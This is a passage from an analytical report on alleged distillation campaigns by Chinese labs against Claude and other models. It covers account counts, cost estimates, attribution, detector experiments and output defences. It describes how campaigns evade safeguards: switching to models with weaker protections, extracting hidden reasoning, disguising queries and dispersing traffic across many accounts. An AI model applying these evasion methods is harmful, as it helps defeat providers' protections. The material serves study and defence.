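|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | up to 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded requests | 30,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
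| Zhipu, ten days of data cleaning | 77,000 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 20,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

The Zhipu row uses the 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted in one cleaning process. If the same 273 accounts made all of the more than 3 million exchanges from those ten days, each averaged about 1,100 a day. The February disclosure gives no dates, so a daily rate can't be calculated from it, only an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the full campaigns.

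Most of these rates would be unremarkable for an ordinary customer. In Alibaba's campaign of April to June, the average account made fewer exchanges in a day than the 30 needed for the 30-step agent job priced earlier. At an assumed 6 cents an exchange, explained below, that account would spend about $46 a month, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows $500. On the campaign's busiest day, the average account made as many exchanges as about 29 such jobs, which is heavy use but possible for one developer running several agents.

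Individual accounts differed widely from these averages, because a provider may ban some within hours while others last for months. Many accounts also belonged to resellers with other customers. Even so, limits on individual accounts would have done little to stop campaigns like these, so Anthropic had to find out which accounts were being used together.

### From exchanges to tokens and dollars

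Anthropic has not published token counts for the campaigns, so any estimate depends on an assumed length for the average exchange. The table below uses three kinds of exchange from the earlier calculations, at the current list price of Opus 5.5:

- One step of a coding agent's job, with caching: 300 output tokens, 1.6 cents
- The average exchange in the medium reference corpus: 2,000 output tokens, 6 cents
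- One hard reasoning problem: 8,000 output tokens, 16.4 cents

| Campaign | Output tokens | Value as agent steps | Value as medium-corpus exchanges | Value as hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 45 billion to 1.2 trillion | $2.4 million | $9.1 million | $25 million |
| Alibaba, April to June | 9 to 230 billion | $460,000 | $1.7 million | $4.7 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 7 to 184 billion | $370,000 | $1.4 million | $3.8 million |
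| MiniMax, February disclosure | 4 to 104 billion | $210,000 | $780,000 | $2.1 million |
| DeepSeek, July | 4 to 97 billion | $190,000 | $730,000 | $2 million |
| Zhipu, June and July | 1 to 27 billion | $54,000 | $204,000 | $560,000 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 0.1 to 3 billion | $6,000 | $24,000 | $66,000 |

Which column fits each campaign is uncertain. Alibaba's campaign targeted agent work and software engineering, which suggests many short steps, but it also collected Claude's reasoning, which makes replies longer. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax that Anthropic disclosed in February. At the medium corpus's 7,000 tokens per exchange, input included, those two campaigns would total about 115 billion tokens.

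The accused companies probably paid much less than these values. Anthropic says the networks the companies used relied on stolen cards and stolen API keys. The three agencies report savings from premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. The campaigns mostly targeted older models, whose prices may have been different.

Priced as medium-corpus exchanges, Alibaba's campaign from May to July would have cost about $3 million a month. Fifteen top-tier accounts could spend that much under Anthropic's current limits. Alibaba used thousands of accounts, most likely because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies and bans the accounts it catches.

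Alibaba's campaign also took about as long as generating the data from stolen weights might have. It collected its exchanges in 92 days, on chips that Anthropic was paying for. Generating the medium corpus, which has a similar number of exchanges, would occupy 512 H100s for 79 days if the teacher cost ten times as much to run as DeepSeek-R1.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

Because the accounts were fraudulent, Anthropic had to infer which laboratories were behind the February campaigns. It used correlated IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany each request) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

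DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the laboratory. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans.

This evidence is stronger than a match in writing style between two models, because it connects requests to people and machines. Its weakness is that laboratories share resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning every request in such a pool to its main user would overstate that user's total. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the traffic, or how often its methods wrongly link an ordinary customer to a campaign.

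### Bans, identity checks and displaced traffic

When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to an illicit campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, but says Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together.

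Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. In February it tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, the routes that fraudsters used most often. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It has made Claude's replies less useful for training other models, for example by summarising the reasoning.

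Safeguards on one model can push a campaign to another. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards on that subject degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American laboratory, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The outcome therefore depended partly on a competitor's defences, which is a good argument for sharing indicators.

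Campaigns can also adapt faster than defences. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A detector that needs weeks of tuning for each new model would miss the most valuable period.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its February letter suggested that its blocking had failed to eliminate distillation, according to Taipei Times (2026).

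In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that providers watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and for unusually heavy use of subscriptions. They also advised comparing activity across model companies, cloud platforms and resellers, and subtly altering the replies to suspected campaigns.

The most complete block came from a measure unrelated to distillation. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Uren (2026) observes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that such controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping almost everyone from using the models.

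The government has been more reluctant to punish individual companies. Reuters reported in June that the administration had been due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren expects the administration to keep holding back and doubts that milder restrictions would have much effect.

### The resale market

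Distillation is only one use of the resale proxies that supply Chinese customers with American models. Uren lists students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers among the buyers, drawing on a profile of the market that Zilan Qian wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk. A laboratory that buys through these proxies is therefore one customer in a large and profitable trade that would continue even if every laboratory stopped distilling.

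Resellers' prices can be 70 to 90% below official ones, partly because resellers use up free credits meant for new customers and split one subscription among several people. Some also charge for a leading model but send the request to a cheaper one, so anyone who builds a dataset through resellers may end up with text from the wrong teacher model.

These discounts could make buying API output cheaper than running stolen weights. A discount of 70 to 90% would cut the price of the medium Opus 5.5 corpus from $9 million to between $0.9 million and $2.7 million, which is less than the $3.8 million estimated for running the costlier teacher from its weights. Resellers probably could not offer that discount on such a volume, because free credits and spare subscription capacity are limited. For a small corpus, though, resale may be the cheapest option.

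According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversation logs from resellers that had recorded users through intermediary applications and routing services. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations.

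A laboratory that buys logs sends no requests, so the provider has no campaign to detect. The provider sees only the original users, each with their own purpose and writing style. It may ban the reseller for other reasons, but the reseller can still sell the conversations it has already recorded. None of the exchange counts above includes SenseTime's purchases.

Logs are worse than a purpose-built corpus in that the buyer can't choose the questions, ask for sixteen answers to each, or be sure which model replied. But the prompts come from real work, which is expensive to imitate. The market also helps someone with stolen weights, who could buy the same logs, keep the prompts and generate new answers with full reasoning.

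### Weaknesses in the evidence

If the attributions are right, the companies collected at least the disclosed totals, but how much more is unknown. The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, supports tighter export controls and sent its June letter ahead of a Senate hearing on AI. Ars Technica describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. None of this makes the accusations false, and figures as specific as Anthropic's 273 accounts and 770,609 exchanges would be risky to invent. But outsiders can't check them, because Anthropic has published its conclusions without the records behind them.

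The joint advisory contains errors that limit its value as independent confirmation. In it, NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1. Three of those, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, which would explain some of the dates but not the three latest.

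The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it without an API account. Such mistakes make the lists unreliable evidence of which teacher model was used to train which student, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened, especially where Anthropic has separate evidence of them.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

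The most disputed accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the joint advisory repeated the claim that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

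*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xian joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. But customers had already had some access to Fable before Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and Anthropic was restoring it at the start of July. A laboratory also doesn't need to train a whole model on a teacher's outputs, because it can add them in fine-tuning, which is much quicker.

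The timing still weakens the accusation. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes near the start of a long post-training process and the dates leave too little time for the remaining steps. Anthropic's own report, published two days after the advisory, also gives the accusation little support. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and it describes an attempt on Fable only in Zhipu's case. Its account of Moonshot is mostly about Opus. Moonshot may well have distilled Claude for K3, but the public evidence suggests that the teacher was Opus.

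### How the companies and the Chinese government replied

The accused companies have said very little. 林 (2026) reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek did not answer a request Bloomberg sent outside office hours. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. Hale (2026) reported in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that in July the company barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over security concerns. The tool had been tracking whether people used it from China.

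China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the day after its release. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said that American companies distil Chinese models. That is true of Nvidia, which has disclosed using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba as teachers.

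The two cases aren't equivalent, because the Chinese developers had published those models' weights. DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow others to train on its outputs, as 林 notes, while Anthropic's forbid it. In the longer Chinese text, 新华网's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson accuses some American AI companies of abusing a dominant position by writing broad regional bans into their user agreements. The spokesperson does not discuss any particular campaign or count.

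Others have attacked the accusers' motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later. Several AI experts quoted by Shen argued that copying a model's output is not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in it. That argument doesn't address the fraud or the breach of contract.

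### How much distillation contributed

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a company benefited from them. It shows how much the company wanted the data, but the benefit depends on what its model could already do and what training followed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

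Lambert has argued since February that the benefit of distillation to these companies is modest. In Interconnects, he estimated that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve post-training, since Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had only 20 billion tokens, but he did not consider that data a crucial factor in their models' abilities.

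Lambert mainly argues that answers bought from another model can't replace the attempts a student model has to generate itself during reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in that stage. He expects distillation to matter less as laboratories spend more of their effort on reinforcement learning. He thinks it is mainly useful for giving a model a first set of worked examples, usually about a million prompts' worth. It helps most when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. As open models improve, they can also provide some of these examples.

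Other writers broadly agree. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says that outputs from leading models are an excellent way to start a model reasoning but are "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would temporarily set back the labs that rely on it, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. By contrast, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that distillation deserves special attention because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it is easier to prevent than most other ways Chinese labs benefit from American technology.

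In February, Lambert dismissed the DeepSeek campaign, which had 150,000 exchanges, as tiny. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many and ten times the number of examples in Guha and colleagues' final set. Low volume is therefore no longer a good reason to think the effect was small.

The argument from reinforcement learning has held up better, but it doesn't show that distillation is unimportant. Claude can grade a student model's attempts and write tasks for it to practise on, and Anthropic says that Zhipu used it for both. Lambert replies that such grading is messy and too expensive to do at scale with the strongest models.

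The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work goes beyond the public evidence. The campaigns were large enough to speed up post-training, especially for agent work and in subjects new to a laboratory. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the collected data, and only the accused laboratories could do that for their own models.

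## Detection experiments: what a provider can tell from its traffic

A provider that sees only the text of its customers' requests can usually detect a simple distillation campaign if the campaign makes up at least a tenth of the traffic it examines. In the two main experiments of 2026, the best detectors did this while raising false alarms in about 2% of cases or fewer. But a campaign's share of a large provider's accounts is probably much smaller, and researchers have found no usable content detector for shares of 2.5% or less. These limits matter only on the API route, because someone who runs the teacher from its weights sends the provider no requests.

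### Account metadata and the content of requests

A provider has evidence about its customers from what they ask and from their account metadata, which includes payment details, network addresses, devices and request times. In the known cases, such as the campaign that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, providers have relied mainly on metadata.

Academic researchers mostly test what a provider can detect from the content of prompts alone. They want to know what a provider could still learn if a careful organisation left no payment or network details connecting its accounts. They also have little choice, because public collections of prompts exist but providers don't release their billing and login records.

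### Judging one account at a time

Early detectors examined each customer separately. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried to protect image classifiers, which people could copy by submitting many pictures and recording the labels. Copying methods at the time started with a few real or random pictures and altered them in controlled steps to make more.

For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the customer's most similar earlier picture with the same label. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while pictures altered in fixed steps produce spikes at a few distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates a standard statistic, W, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

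On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two copying methods after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms from simulated customers. Detection was harder on a model that recognizes road signs, where a threshold that produced no false alarms missed one of four copying methods. A stricter threshold caught all four, but raised many false alarms when a customer sent a series of pictures of the same sign, as a self-driving car might.

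PRADA keeps a separate record for each customer, so it has less evidence when a campaign uses many accounts, a weakness that Juuti and colleagues acknowledged. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, the average account made about six exchanges a day and would have taken more than two weeks to reach 100.

PRADA also depended on attackers using the copying methods of its day. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to later methods, including one that queries the model with real images from another dataset. It works even less well on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that the original version, when tested on text queries, flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

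### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues propose examines a window of 1,500 requests, which can come from one account or many. A small language model first turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares the new window with a batch of past ordinary requests using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

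MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two ordinary requests, y and y′ are two requests from the new window, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical requests and falls toward 0 the more they differ. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between ordinary requests, 0.50 between requests in the new window, and 0.25 between an ordinary request and one from the new window. The result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. If the new window were ordinary too, all three averages would be about 0.30 and the result would be close to zero.

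The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing pairs of ordinary batches 1,000 times and taking the 95th percentile of the results, which requires no examples of attacks. In testing, 0.3% of ordinary windows set off the alarm. This is lower than the 5% one might expect, probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 ordinary batches, which evens out chance differences.

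The test matched four published methods of copying language models with suitable ordinary requests, making 14 pairs. In one pair, the attacker explored a chatbot's medical knowledge, and the ordinary requests were medical questions from real chatbot users. The table shows how often three detectors raised an alarm when attackers sent different shares of the requests in a window.

| Detector | False alarms | 5% attacker | 10% attacker | 25% attacker | 50% attacker | All attacker |
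|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance from average | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The distance method measures how far requests lie from the average ordinary request. It detected more of the most diluted attacks than MMD, but it raised a false alarm for about one in seven windows of ordinary traffic, which would be unmanageable on a busy service.

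Detection requires large windows of requests. On five of the pairs, when attackers sent 5% of the requests, MMD raised an alarm for 74.4% of windows with 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows with 100. The smaller windows contained only five attacker requests each, too few to stand out from chance variation.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The attacks and the ordinary requests mostly came from different collections, so telling them apart may be easier than telling a laboratory's coding questions from other developers'. An alarm for a mixed window also doesn't show which accounts caused it.

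The provider also needs a record of past traffic, free of attackers' requests, to use as a reference for comparison. When attackers had sent 1% of the reference requests, detection at a 5% attacker share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they had sent 5% of the reference requests, 62.7% of ordinary windows set off the alarm. According to the joint advisory, Chinese companies have been distilling American models since at least late 2024, so a provider's records may well include some of their requests.

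### Ordinary users who look coordinated

MMD checks whether traffic as a whole is unusual. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to identify which accounts were working together. Khilar developed the detectors on about one million user messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The messages came from 98,331 internet addresses, and Khilar treated each address as an account.

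Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts each to this traffic. A campaign sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 per account. That is about as many as a typical user sends, so no account stood out by volume.

Each week, the main detectors:

1. measure how each account's topics differ from the previous four weeks' traffic;
2. look for a group of accounts whose topics differ in the same way;
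3. score how distinctive that group is and compare the score with those from past weeks.

Ordinary users also form such groups. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company's software may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector that looks for the most coordinated group will always find one, so it can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

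Let M be the highest score that any ordinary group reaches in a week. For a false alarm rate of α, the provider sets the threshold B so that

P(M ≤ B) = 1 − α,

and detects a campaign only if its score is above B. If α is 1%, B is the level that ordinary groups stay below in 99 weeks out of 100.

Khilar also proves a limit on any detector of this kind. If an ordinary group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a proportion π of weeks, a detector with a false alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. A detector can exceed this limit only by using another kind of evidence.

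The barrier also changes over time. Khilar compared weeks of real traffic with copies whose messages had been shuffled among accounts. By one measure, real accounts were 1.14 times as coordinated as shuffled ones during the development period and 2.22 times in later weeks. A provider therefore has to keep measuring its own traffic.

### The test on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar had adjusted the detectors after seeing their results on 24 of the development weeks, so those results could be too optimistic. For the final test, Khilar fixed every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The simulated campaigns sent questions from a public mathematics dataset. The three main detectors caught them in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks, with false alarm rates of 1.8 to 1.9%. The intended rate was 1%, so a provider should expect roughly twice as many false alarms as it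 plans for.

Methods that analyze accounts one at a time caught these campaigns in at most 1% of the development weeks. Analyzing accounts in groups therefore catches far more, at least when a campaign keeps to a narrow subject. In those weeks, the detector that later scored 86% caught 93% of mathematics campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only about 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca's broad mix of tasks.

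The detectors respond to unusual shared topics, whatever the reason. Companies and researchers often test a model by asking it every question in a public benchmark. When Khilar simulated this innocent testing with three or ten accounts, the same detector raised an alarm in 87 to 88% of the untouched weeks, about as often as it did for distillation.

In the development weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts in the groups this detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but those groups contained only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

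The biggest limitation is that the 50 campaign accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts examined, whereas they would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When Khilar reduced their share to between 0.4% and 2.5%, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Even a campaign of 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic linked to Alibaba in its June letter, would be 2.5% of a service with a million accounts.

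WildChat is also an imperfect substitute for API traffic. Its users chatted with a consumer service, while API customers often run software that sends similar prompts all day, so ordinary API accounts could look more coordinated than WildChat users. Several people can also share one internet address. Khilar did not simulate campaigns that forward real customers' requests, although Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of running them.

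### Finding the rest of a campaign

Content is more useful once the provider has identified some of the accounts by other means. The detector had failed because it picked the wrong group of accounts. When Khilar specified the campaign's accounts, they still scored above the threshold in pools of up to 10,000. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the detector could find 96 to 100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for others with similar topics. This is a best case, because it assumes the provider knows the campaign's size and can set the threshold with hindsight.

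Request times can also help a provider link accounts. A campaign usually runs on a limited number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the full reply and then sends another, sometimes from a different account. With eight workers and forty accounts, about eight accounts are busy at any moment and another starts soon after one finishes, a pattern that forty independent customers wouldn't produce.

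Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with a fifth of a group's accounts and used timing to rank all the other accounts. For the most easily recognised arrangements, a randomly chosen account from the group ranked above an unrelated one 92 to 100% of the time after 20 minutes of traffic, compared with 50% for guessing. This held on a live test system with 742 accounts and in records from a real service, where the simulated groups were hidden among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. For other arrangements on the test system, the figure was 64 to 81%.

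A legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts was among the easiest groups to find. Timing can show that accounts share software, but the provider needs other evidence to decide whether they are distilling its model.

### What a hidden campaign gives up

Campaigns that disguise their requests are harder to detect. To find out whether the disguise makes the collected data less useful for training, Khilar trained small student models on the prompts and answers that each kind of campaign would collect, then tested the models on school mathematics problems.

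The main student model had 360 million parameters and at first solved 3.5% of the problems. Training on 3,000 examples from an easily detected campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. An undisguised campaign with only 1,000 examples raised it by 7.5 points. In this experiment, then, the builder gained less than a third as much per request when hiding the campaign.

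Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a test with film reviews. Disguising the requests reduced the student model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. It also cut detection from 84% to between 70 and 78% when attackers sent 5% of the requests, but detection stayed at 100% when they sent at least 10%.

It is unclear whether a large laboratory would face the same trade-off. Khilar used only 400 test problems, so the gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers, and the training answers came from existing datasets and logs, not from a live teacher. The trade-off also disappeared with a student that could already do some mathematics. That student gained 9.8 points from 100 examples and no more from 900, and disguised examples worked just as well. The training probably taught it little more than how to present its answers. A laboratory with a capable model might therefore lose little by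 disguising its examples if it only wants to change how the model responds, and more if it wants to teach the model something new.

Detection can also come too late. In the untouched weeks, the detectors typically caught an undisguised mathematics campaign at the end of its first week. By then the campaign had sent 1,640 requests, enough to raise the small student's score by about 8.8 points. To prevent most of that gain, a provider would have to act within days or hours.

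### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Because distillers are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and distillers control 500 of them. If its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 2% of everyone else's, it flags 450 distillers' accounts and 1,990 innocent ones, so 82% of the flagged accounts are innocent.

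In general, the innocent share of flagged accounts is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d · b],

where b is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, f is the false alarm rate per account and d is the share of distillers' accounts that the detector flags. The table keeps d at 90%.

| Distillers' accounts per 100,000 | False alarm rate | Distillers' accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent share |
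|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 45 | 1,999 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

If 50 accounts belong to distillers, most flagged accounts belong to honest customers even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose about two honest customers for each distiller's account it removed.

The false alarm rates in the two experiments can't go directly into this formula because they count windows of traffic, not accounts. But Khilar estimates that one of the detectors would flag about 160 ordinary accounts a week on a service with 100,000. If a campaign used 50 accounts and the detector found all of them, 160 of the 210 flagged accounts, or 76%, would be innocent.

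A second source of evidence can rule out most of the innocent accounts. Suppose the provider checks the 2,440 accounts in the first example with another test that also flags 90% of distillers' accounts and 2% of innocent ones. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, 405 distillers' accounts and about 40 innocent ones remain, and the innocent share falls from 82% to 9%. But the mistakes may well be related, since a company that benchmarks models from several accounts could look suspicious for both what it asks and when. A person should therefore still review each case before the provider bans anyone.

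### Providers' own detectors

Providers can combine content, timing and account records across all their customers, so their detectors may be much better than the published ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes this as a reduction in the reasoning data that attackers can extract, so the figure may not apply to ordinary answers.

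许 also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. That is much faster than the weekly detectors in Khilar's experiments. A student would learn little from one such account, but a campaign with thousands of them could still collect a lot of data.

Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of less than 0.1% for one of its classifiers. Khilar treats this as the error rate for account bans, but 许 says the classifier blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. If the rate applies to each request, a customer who makes 1,000 ordinary requests a day might have up to one blocked by mistake, which is far less serious than losing the account. The rate doesn't measure how many banned customers were innocent.

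Outsiders also cannot test these systems, because Anthropic has not released the detectors or the traffic they examine. 许 reports that the company has turned away paying distillers whose use ran to trillions of tokens. The medium reference corpus contains about one trillion tokens, including input, so Anthropic can evidently detect distillation on that scale, but the reported total does not show how much it misses.

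## Tests of protected outputs and of finished models

A provider that can't stop a distiller from collecting replies can still try to make those replies poor training data. In public experiments, most methods either left the student model almost unharmed or made the replies worse for ordinary customers. Marking the text so that the provider can later recognise a student trained on it has worked better. Nearly all of these measures depend on software that runs alongside the model, so they don't affect someone who runs stolen weights.

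### Changing what the customer receives

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared four simple defences, most of them at several strengths. The teacher and the student both came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the student trained on 10,000 replies about mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang used two measures:

retained benefit = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

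cost to users = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

A good defence would push the first number well below 1 and keep the second near 0. The table shows the student's scores and the loss to users, averaged over the three tests.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
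| Rewording, strongest setting | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7% |
| Wrong answers in 30% of replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 10% |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 5% |
| Only the final answer returned | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31% |

Rewording the outputs gave no protection against distillation, and it broke enough programs to lower the teacher's programming score by 12%. Deliberate mistakes hurt customers far more than distillers. At the 30% setting, the mistakes cut the teacher's mathematics score by 24% and the student's by 2%.

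Returning only the final answer more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not affect its programming score. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the reasoning a student needs.

The mathematics result may be exaggerated. Jiang reports that removing the steps also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change the answer. The filter may also have garbled or deleted many answers, and the student would then have trained on the damaged ones.

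An experiment with web agents found a smaller effect. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student completed 41.5% of its tasks on websites after training on the teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 250 characters was worse than deleting it. The student then completed only 26.8% of the tasks, perhaps because it learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

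### Hidden reasoning in commercial models

Commercial providers hide less than Jiang did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replace the separate reasoning trace with a summary, so customers can't check the original reasoning. The providers leave the final answer unchanged, including any steps explained in it.

In a long conversation, the customer's software has to send the earlier reasoning back so Claude can continue from it. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning, but distillers have still found ways to extract it. Preserved thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, blocks one common extraction method. The API checks that each piece of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if any of them has changed.

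According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Several models also ignore encrypted reasoning from an unlinked account, which makes it harder for distillers to continue saved conversations from new accounts after a ban.

The change also affects honest developers. Many agents shorten old parts of a conversation or change their tools partway through, and their developers may have to rewrite them. Developers can instead tell the API to drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then use many more output tokens, which they pay for. Anthropic describes what the change is meant to prevent but gives no measurement of how much it reduces distillation.

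### Antidistillation sampling

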